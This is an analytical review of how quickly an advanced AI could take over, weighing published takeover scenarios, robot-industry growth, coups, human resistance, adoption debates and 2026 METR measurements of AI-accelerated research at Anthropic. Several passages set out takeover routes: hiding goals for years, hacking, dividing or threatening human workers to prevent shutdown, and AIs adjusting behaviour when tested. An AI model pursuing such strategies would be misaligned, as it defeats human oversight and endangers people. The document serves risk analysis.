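| *AI 2027*, darker ending | Outdoes the best human programmers | 9 months | Trust, an arms race, robots, weapons | At most about 2½ years | Stop when they find signs of deception |
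| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Very capable, but not superintelligent | Long, and completed late | Intrusion, human helpers, a pandemic, robots | Near zero, because most control comes first | Notice the escape and withhold computers |
| Christiano | Automates AI research | A few months | One company, then the internet, other organisations and human allies | Depends on how fast the snowball grows | Build the means to slow down in time |

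None of these scenarios goes from threshold to control within a few weeks. Christiano's comes closest, because he gives improvement only a few months and the seizure of power could be quick if the AI faced weak defences. But the months of improvement alone are several times longer than a few weeks.

This is weaker evidence against the extreme claim than it seems. Somebody who wants to persuade sceptics has a reason to give the AI less than its full powers and to include only steps that readers can follow. A takeover in three weeks would make a poor story, because the writer could not explain most of what the machine did. But the people who wrote these four scenarios take the danger extremely seriously, and three of them had years to work out a faster version in detail. A supporter of the extreme claim would have to say which of the delays in these scenarios an AI could skip.

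### How fast robots and factories could multiply

An AI that needs to replace human workers has to build machines, which takes time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, followed by a rapid expansion of industry. AI research effort, counted in human-equivalent researchers, has been growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If the two were equal at the start of a year, AI would be doing about 25 times as much research as people by the end.

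The paper predicts that mathematics, computer science and computational biology will speed up more than drug development and high-energy physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. For the same reason, work on software that attacks computers would probably speed up more than work on weapons such as new aircraft or pathogens.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, considers how fast physical production could grow. At first, AI would direct human workers task by task, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology, a system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. Eventually, machines on the scale of living cells might copy themselves in days or weeks, as many organisms do.

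A doubling time of one year is extremely fast by economic standards, but at that rate a stock of one million robots would gain only about 41,000 in three weeks. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or ten years at a steady pace. If experience made each doubling take 20% less time than the last, all ten would take about four and a half years, and the tenth would take seven weeks. The expansion would look explosive by then, but only after years of growth that anyone could see in satellite images.

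Cell-sized machines would multiply faster than robots and factories. If they doubled every five days, their number would grow eighteenfold in three weeks and a thousandfold in fifty days. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario skips the robots and factories and goes more or less directly to this last stage. A superintelligence that could not do that would have to go through the slower stages to build the equipment it lacked.

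Superior weapons also have to be produced. To be a hundred years ahead of every army after three weeks, the AI would have to do everything, including building and testing, about 1,700 times as fast as people. It might be able to think that fast, but nobody has suggested how to make steel, chips or aircraft 1,700 times as fast.

### Control without new factories

An AI doesn't have to build an army if it can use an existing one. People who seize power usually do it by getting existing soldiers, officials and broadcasters to obey them, and when that works, it can take only days.

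A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought paper, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them would no longer need human supporters. The people who run an AI project could also build systems secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass their security tests. The paper is about humans who seize power, but an AI that controlled those systems could seize power in the same way.

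This is the best argument for a short takeover time, but it also counts against the extreme claim, because a takeover using military robots can be quick only after armies have bought a great many of them and handed over real authority. People would spend years making these preparations, for their own reasons, before a seizure that might last a weekend.

Some routes need less preparation. The ones Christiano discussed, according to BetaKit, are cyber attacks, manipulation campaigns, new weapons, and the seizure of robots and other physical infrastructure. An AI can begin the first two from inside a data centre, and both might get it other people's weapons. It would then control things that took humans decades to build, without needing industrial growth. But it would gain only the machines that already exist, and it would still depend on people to keep most of them running.

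### Whether people could stop it

The most natural objection is that people would fight back. Governments have armies and police, and can cut the power to a data centre or freeze a bank account. Conquerors such as Napoleon depended on the loyalty of many followers, which they earned in person and through their victories. It is hard to see how an AI that communicates by text or video would inspire the same loyalty. If it chose a human to speak for it, it would depend on somebody who could betray it.

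Gibbs reports Christiano's reply that the AI would not face a united humanity. It could recruit allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government tried to shut down AI, ordinary people might not know whether AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. In his words, "It's going to be very unclear what is happening." Countries and companies would also hesitate to switch off systems that their rivals were still using.

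Speed would help the AI in the same way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical Cuban Missile Crisis that runs ten times as fast, lasting 31 hours and leaving President Kennedy 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as people could do nearly six years of thinking in three weeks, while the officials opposing it would sleep for about a third of those three weeks.

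Confusion and speed make a slow or mistaken response likely, but they don't show that the response would fail. The AI must still turn a few weeks of disorder into control that lasts after people have understood what happened. It would have to do this in many countries at once, some of which would cut their connections out of fear. Resistance is therefore a better argument against a takeover within weeks than against a takeover at all.

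Another difficulty is keeping the plan secret. An AI that steals computing time, moves money and recruits helpers leaves traces of each. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that somebody discovers the plot and acts on it. The AI then has an 86% chance of getting through three weeks undiscovered, but less than a 2% chance of getting through eighteen months. The real chance would vary from week to week, but the physical steps take too long for a plan that depends on hiding.

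The AIs in these scenarios avoid this trap by hiding less. In *AI 2027*, everyone knows that the superintelligence exists and what work it does. It hides only its goals, which an AI can do for years without leaving financial records or stealing anything. Christiano points out that today's AIs can already recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator, as Gibbs reports. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”* (2026), Christiano also expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, which would force them to rely on AI to check AI.

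This reply seems right, but it is a reason to expect a slow takeover. An AI that people trust can wait, and would be foolish to act early. Acting quickly makes sense mainly for an AI that expects its developer to discover, retrain or replace it soon. Such an AI might attempt a takeover within weeks because it had no better option, but its chance of success would be much lower.

People also run nearly everything an AI needs. They replace failed chips, supply power stations with fuel, and repair the cooling systems in data centres. If an AI killed its human workers before it had robots to replace them, it would soon shut down. This is a strong objection to extinction within weeks, and it explains why the AI in *AI 2027* waits so long.

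It is less effective against takeover, because rulers have always depended on the people they rule. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested to Patel in 2023 that AIs could make attractive offers to countries that cooperated with them. Those countries would keep the machines running and might get protection or new technology in return. The AIs would need enough people to obey them and everyone else to stay out of their way.

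The AI's dependence on human workers would still affect how quickly it could take over. As long as engineers could shut the AI down by walking out together, the takeover would be incomplete because people could reverse it. The AI would have to prevent such a walkout, either by frightening and dividing the workers or by building enough robots to replace them. Threats might work within weeks if the AI had already captured terrible weapons, but Davidson and Hadshar estimate that building enough robots would take years.

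The last major objection is that new technology requires trial and error. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from first designs to large-scale production, and an American aircraft carrier can take ten years to build and fit out. An AI could draw up the plans faster, but it would also need materials, precise machine tools and test results. Similarly, if a biological weapon had to work on the first attempt, its designer would need to experiment on living things, and those experiments can go no faster than the biological processes involved.

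Some of those fifteen years went on budgets, contracts and pilot safety, which a hostile AI could ignore. An AI with greater understanding would also need fewer experiments. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be so broadly capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Hacking is one large field in which AIs can already practise at full speed, because a computer can test an attempted intrusion against other software and return the result at once.

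That exception matters because an AI with only three weeks is very unlikely to invent, test and mass-produce a new weapon, but it might break into systems that people have already built. How much power it gained would depend on how many armies, banks, factories and public services people had connected to software, and how much those systems could do without human approval.

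## Since 2025: the argument that adoption takes decades

Past technologies suggest that people are slow to connect new machines to their armies, banks and factories. Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that an AI's capability determines its power, based a general forecast on that record in *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, not to call it minor, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

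Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects would arrive gradually even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because both benefits and harms come mainly from using AI, not from developing it.

### Four stages, each with its own limit

In the essay, an invention is a new method, such as the language model, and an innovation is a product that people can use. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of adoption, which may require firms, laws and customs to change. Narayanan later applied a four-stage version of this framework to software engineering in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul.

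| Stage | In software engineering | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Models that write better code | Computing power, cost, researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Coding agents | Unreliability, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Programmers find out which uses work | The time people need to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Perhaps firms write their own software instead of buying it | Laws, organisation, and the need for many people to agree |

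Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software. The table's entry for that stage is his speculation.

Driverless cars illustrate the limit on how quickly products can be developed. They improve much as AlphaZero did at chess and Go: a better system can gather more experience, which makes it better still. AlphaZero took hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much further each new version could drive than the last.

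Mistakes may also appear only once a tool is in use. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as setting insurance rates or judging the risk of crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

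Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. Self-driving cars may therefore have taken two decades because AI at the time needed so much experience, and a later AI might need far less. This is a good answer about learning, but a car company must also show that its cars are safe. If a certain kind of accident happens once in a hundred million miles, a short trial will probably miss it, however quickly the car learned to drive.

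### How factories took to electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, electric power had no clear effect on productivity statistics until almost forty years later.

Electricity worked throughout those years, but factory owners were using it in buildings designed for steam. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and belts and gears carried its power to the machines. At first, owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, which saved them little. The large gains came when they realised that electricity can deliver power wherever a machine needs it, so they could arrange the factory around the production line instead of the engine.

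Workers had more autonomy under the new layout, so employers had to change how they hired and trained people. Finding out what worked required experiments in many industries. Narayanan compares the early electric factories to the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for employees. He expects the big gains only after people reorganise the work itself.

The case shows that decades can pass between a working technology and most of its economic benefit. To fit forty years of adjustment into three weeks, people would have to adjust about 700 times as fast. But some of the old obstacles are smaller for AI. Much office work already happens on computers, so a firm can try an AI without constructing a new building. An AI might also design the new organisation and teach people to work in it, which an electric motor could not do.

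### Why AGI would not be a milestone

If the effects depend on all four stages, no single laboratory advance can bring them about. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world rather than a property of the AI. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think society should not and will not allow this, so even an extremely able AI could not do the whole job.

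Automation also changes which work is valuable. Once machines do a task cheaply, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect a large part of the economy to be automated all at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power leads to the same conclusion about danger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, but also orders materials, directs experiments and gives people instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor count the theorems and novels as capabilities, while the rest depends on what people allow the AI to do.

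The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes loss of control as happening in two steps, with capability leading to power and power leading to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to give it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising, but think people can stop it from leading to power. They recommend audits, monitoring, strict limits on access, and automatic cut-offs.

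They also expect careless companies to lose out in the market. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, became the leader in driverless cars, while its rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The example is encouraging, but car crashes are public and usually happen one at a time, so regulators and customers get repeated chances to react. A failure inside an AI company might be harder to see. The essay also leaves out military AI, where commanders may feel the strongest pressure to hand over authority to machines.

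### Whether AI can deploy itself

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a median estimate of ten years for the "diffusion gap", the delay between AGI and its wide use in knowledge work. He gives no figure for 75%, because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

Alexander based the ten-year figure on the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halved that time because AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, including company revenue at the same stage.

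Alexander expects a shorter gap if AI can manage its own adoption. Firms that bought computers also had to hire technicians and security experts and buy specialist software. An AGI could start connecting itself to a firm's systems the day after the firm signed the contract, and could even plan the staff's training. He thinks this consideration would outweigh the others once AI became superintelligent.

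Regulation could lengthen the gap, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to gaps of more than ten years. But he notes that regulators delayed even Waymo by only about five years. Some jobs need no government approval, and he expects AI's success in those to help it get approval for others.

AI that installs itself would remove much of the delay in early adoption, but it would help less where many people have to agree on a change. In a September 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems this causes have become obvious. Engineers already know how to build a better system, so a more intelligent engineer would not remove the main obstacle.

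The AI Futures Project answers that a superintelligence could influence the officials to cut the red tape. The speed of adoption would then depend partly on persuasion, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, the prediction doesn't apply when approving a useful product is in an official's own interest, and an AI could speed up many approvals by making honest arguments and doing the paperwork.

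### Cautious and reckless adopters

Alexander and his colleagues also think Narayanan and Kapoor focus on careful adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. After an update in July 2025, Grok, the social network X's AI, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X withdrew it briefly, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

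They add that a language model is unusually easy to fit into existing work. A lawyer can consult it like a paralegal, and a politician like a member of staff, without any new procedure. They also say that people often start using it without asking their employers. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

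Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors differently. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Both surveys date from about the same time, so the gap between 12% and 76% presumably comes from differences in who was surveyed and what counted as a clinical decision. Neither figure measures how often a doctor changed a treatment because of the AI's advice.

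The same difficulty applies to ChatGPT's early growth. It reached 100 million users in about two months, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor it had only about 200 million a year later. They argue that the first users were curious people trying something new, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. Doubling from 100 million in a year is still fast for any product, so this comparison is weak evidence of slow adoption. Their figures on use are stronger evidence. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

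### How far adoption has come

Surveys find that many people use AI, but most use it lightly. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used it.

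Later surveys suggest that workplaces were still adapting slowly. *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (The Indian Express, February 2026) reports that 38% of employees told Gallup in late 2025 that their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same as three months earlier. In a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow" compared with what was possible. *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* (Business Standard column, August 2026) cites a global workforce survey by PwC in which 14% used generative AI daily and 6% used agents.

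The revenue figures are more favourable. The Economist's *Will anybody use AI as much as coders?*, also from August 2026, puts yearly revenue from the use of AI at around $150 billion. It calculates that covering the cost of the data centres under construction would take $2.5 trillion a year by the end of the decade, almost seventeen times as much. Revenue would have to double roughly once a year until then.

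Programmers have bought much of the AI sold so far. Four fifths of software developers say they use an AI coding tool, and the combined yearly revenue of four coding start-ups rose from about $800 million to $6 billion in little more than a year. One research firm estimates that coding brought in more than half of the combined recurring revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. AI tools for lawyers are growing too, but three of their leading makers together earn only about $1 billion. The Economist suggests that code may be a special case because the internet is full of it, a computer can test it, and the work involves less dealing with people.

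Software is therefore the best available test of what happens once AI becomes very good at a job and workers adopt it eagerly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, found no sign of the mass layoffs many people had predicted. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder gave AI as the reason, but the company was under financial pressure and its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic. In March 2025, New York State began asking companies whether AI had contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs.

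These filings depend on what companies choose to admit. They also miss the more likely effect, which is reduced hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which firms respond to AI this way rather than by dismissing workers. So the New York figures are good evidence against sudden mass dismissals but weak evidence about the total effect on work.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the result by dividing a programmer's job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that works for the customer. AI mostly speeds up the building. If building takes a third of a project's time and AI does it instantly, the project still takes two thirds as long as before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that coding activity rose far more than software releases did, which fits this explanation.

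The argument is weakest where it assumes that people will keep doing the deciding and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI alone won't take over those parts. Today's evidence can't confirm that, because it comes from AI that still needs people for them. A superintelligence that could question customers, choose the product and take responsibility for its faults would not face the same bottleneck, unless customers insisted on dealing with a person.

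Forecasting records suggest that each side has been right about different things. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded the latter point. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reached a similar judgement in November. He leans towards the sceptics but finds none of their arguments conclusive, and he thinks the arguments show at most that the changes will be slower, more uneven and smaller than enthusiasts expect.

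### Whether a takeover needs adoption

Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy does little to hold back an AI company, so an intelligence explosion could happen while hospitals still use old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project considers AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces the most important adopters. A laboratory faces little regulation, its staff are expert users, and it can use a new model for research before any customer has seen it.

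Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loop would produce superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. But they acknowledge in a note to their follow-up to AI as Normal Technology that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan went further in September 2026, warning that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its own successor, could end human control. He expects people to keep control even if AI does every research task that anyone can specify, because they would still do the work that connects the tasks. He suggests that governments regulate fully closed loops directly. His main worry about self-improvement is therefore something that could happen inside one company, before most of the economy had changed.

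Some global effects don't require anyone to use AI, because people act on what they expect. In January 2026 an index of North American software companies lost 15% of its value, its largest monthly fall in 17 years, as investors feared that AI would replace software. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. A convincing report that a laboratory had built a superintelligence could therefore shake markets and governments within days, before the AI had done anything outside the laboratory.

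Taking over the world is much harder than frightening investors, and the dispute over takeover is about how an AI would get access. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe power as something people grant. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took access the company had not given them, and it did not have to adopt them first. They could do this because the company's computers were already online. Banks, power companies and armies have also spent decades connecting their equipment to networks, for reasons unrelated to AI.

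A takeover would have to wait for further adoption only if an AI could not gain and keep control using those existing connections alone. The two sides disagree about whether it could.

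## 2026: measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

How soon an AI company could build a superintelligence depends partly on how much AI already speeds up the company's own research. The growth models used guesses for this figure because companies did not share the best evidence, such as the test scores of unreleased models. In August 2026, Anthropic let an outside team look at its records.

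A team from METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons, studied Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

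A twofold speed-up is large for any field of research, but three weeks at that pace produce only six weeks of ordinary progress.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it received. The list includes test scores for internal models, the compute used in training, records of how efficient the algorithms had become, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

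In return, Anthropic could remove anything it wanted from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and state which ones depended on the missing material. METR writes in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it all together.

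Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts by arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a sensible reason, but the cuts leave everyone else dependent on METR's judgement.

METR has some independence. According to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so a reputation for rapid progress may have benefited it. But METR also published its finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, which was awkward for the company.

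### The bend in the test scores

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, one year's gain would previously have taken almost 23 months.

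Unreleased models make a difference to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributes the difference to the newer models. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out. Almost every version still gave a factor of about two, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

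The philosopher Toby Ord estimates from the same scores that progress became only 1.4 times as fast. As Rodriguez explains, Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose again that the index used to gain 10 points a year and then gained 19. If 5 of those points came from a one-off jump, the other 14 would mean progress was 1.4 times as fast as before.

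When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it put the index's earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year and an early version of Mythos 5.8 points above that trend. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, the index would gain about 26 points in a year. Subtracting the 5.8 points leaves about 20, or roughly 1.5 times the earlier rate. This rough check makes Ord's reading quite plausible on the public evidence.

One reply is that the scores kept climbing after Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the public models could believe in a single step followed by progress at the old pace, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. They do count against a step with no acceleration, but less against Ord's estimate, which combines a step with a smaller acceleration. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR agrees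 that the hidden evidence made it take a factor of two more seriously. METR may well be right, but nobody outside the two organisations, including Ord, can examine this evidence.

The comparison also depends on the earlier period being normal. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate had been 12 points a year instead of 10, 19 points a year would be only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who separated efficiency from capability in the growth models, checked the result against public data. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on it but was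 convinced.

Progress across the industry had also sped up before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress even when AI is not speeding up AI research, so METR also had to investigate the cause of the acceleration it found.

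### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but that had also been true before October 2025. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration, but METR doubted they could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If overall progress is twice as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast.

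Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Part of the remaining evidence is that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Most of the rest comes from staff. One researcher said that the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." This is a believable way for AI to speed up research, but METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration appeared.

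METR had not expected much acceleration, because progress normally depends on growing compute and because ideas get harder to find. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more compute, and compute kept growing at its old pace, progress from better methods would have to be 2.8 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast. The effect on the research itself may therefore be larger than METR's headline figure.

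Other measurements of AI's effect at Anthropic give very different answers.

| What it measures | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | 12 times | Quick guesses in informal polls |
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Counts lines, whatever their quality |
| A researcher's total output, worked out from the code | Over 2 times | Assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code |
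| Growth in test scores (METR) | 1.9 times | Covers only tasks that are easy to grade |
| Growth in test scores (Ord) | 1.4 times | Leaves out the evidence Anthropic removed |

Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. METR had found before that such answers are hard to interpret. In its survey of AI use (METR, 2026), the median respondent said AI had made them 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. An engineer who builds three tools in the time one used to take has tripled their speed, but the second and third tools may have been hardly worth building.

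The code figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the rise still implies a large gain. To see why, suppose that coding is a third of a researcher's job, that output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, and that the rest of the work stays the same. Eight times as much code then doubles output. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises by about 60%. In all of Kwa's own models, output more than doubled, but he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

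The largest figures don't necessarily contradict the smallest. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of the research effort at about two thirds in the case where researchers and compute can partly replace each other. If researchers supply the other third, making each of them 12 times as productive speeds up research by the cube root of 12, about 2.3 times. So the staff could be right about their own productivity while the company's progress only roughly doubles, because their experiments still have to share the same computers.

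### What the companies report about automation

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on how much of the research AI does, rather than how fast the research goes. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the index, so a mistake that the models share would affect all the estimates.

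If that 26% took up about a quarter of the researchers' time, and Claude did it instantly but gave no other help, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would also have to help a lot with the work that people still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

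OpenAI's research organisation now records 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, the agents' total was still below that of the people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

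An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. Even if the two were worth the same, 3.1 extra days of work for each human workday would make the research workforce 4.1 times as large. With compute supplying two thirds of the effort, that would speed up research by only 1.6 times. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had given its staff both more compute and better agents, and this figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

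OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six stages of research, from choosing a direction to reporting the results. The agents' work on building and running experiments increased between January and August, but they rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built its planned "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today".

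Anthropic's risk reports show why companies' assessments of themselves need outside checks. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. In the autumn, METR found something close to this.

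Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes two years of progress happen in one. In its August report, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but that it was less confident of this than before because its models had begun to reach the maximum scores on the tests (Benzinga, 2026). METR later used Anthropic's private numbers to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times, just under the threshold of 2. Readers of the public report could not have known it was that close.

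Whether 1.97 was below the line also depends on the definition. If only AI's contribution counts and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, the figure is about 1.8. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the line, based on its current speed and what it expects from its next models.

### Whether one gain leads to the next

A company can double its speed with a good tool and then stay at that speed, so one doubling doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. In a short research update on the economics of recursive self-improvement, published in METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

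METR's autumn result can't show whether the gains from AI assistance will shrink or grow with each round, because it gives only one clear increase in speed. If the first round raised the speed-up factor from 1 to 2 and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the factor approaches 3 and never passes it. If each later round instead adds twice as much as the one before, the factor reaches 8 after two more rounds and is still climbing. Burtsev's reproduction number is 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, but the two cases look the same until the second round.

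The analysis of test scores fits one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one after it. A second bend would be much better evidence of a loop than a more precise estimate of the first. METR says it saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, and warns that it may have given this evidence too little weight. The published version does not include enough data for others to judge whether the further rise amounts to a second bend.

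METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant ones in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. It was not confident in this result because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis.

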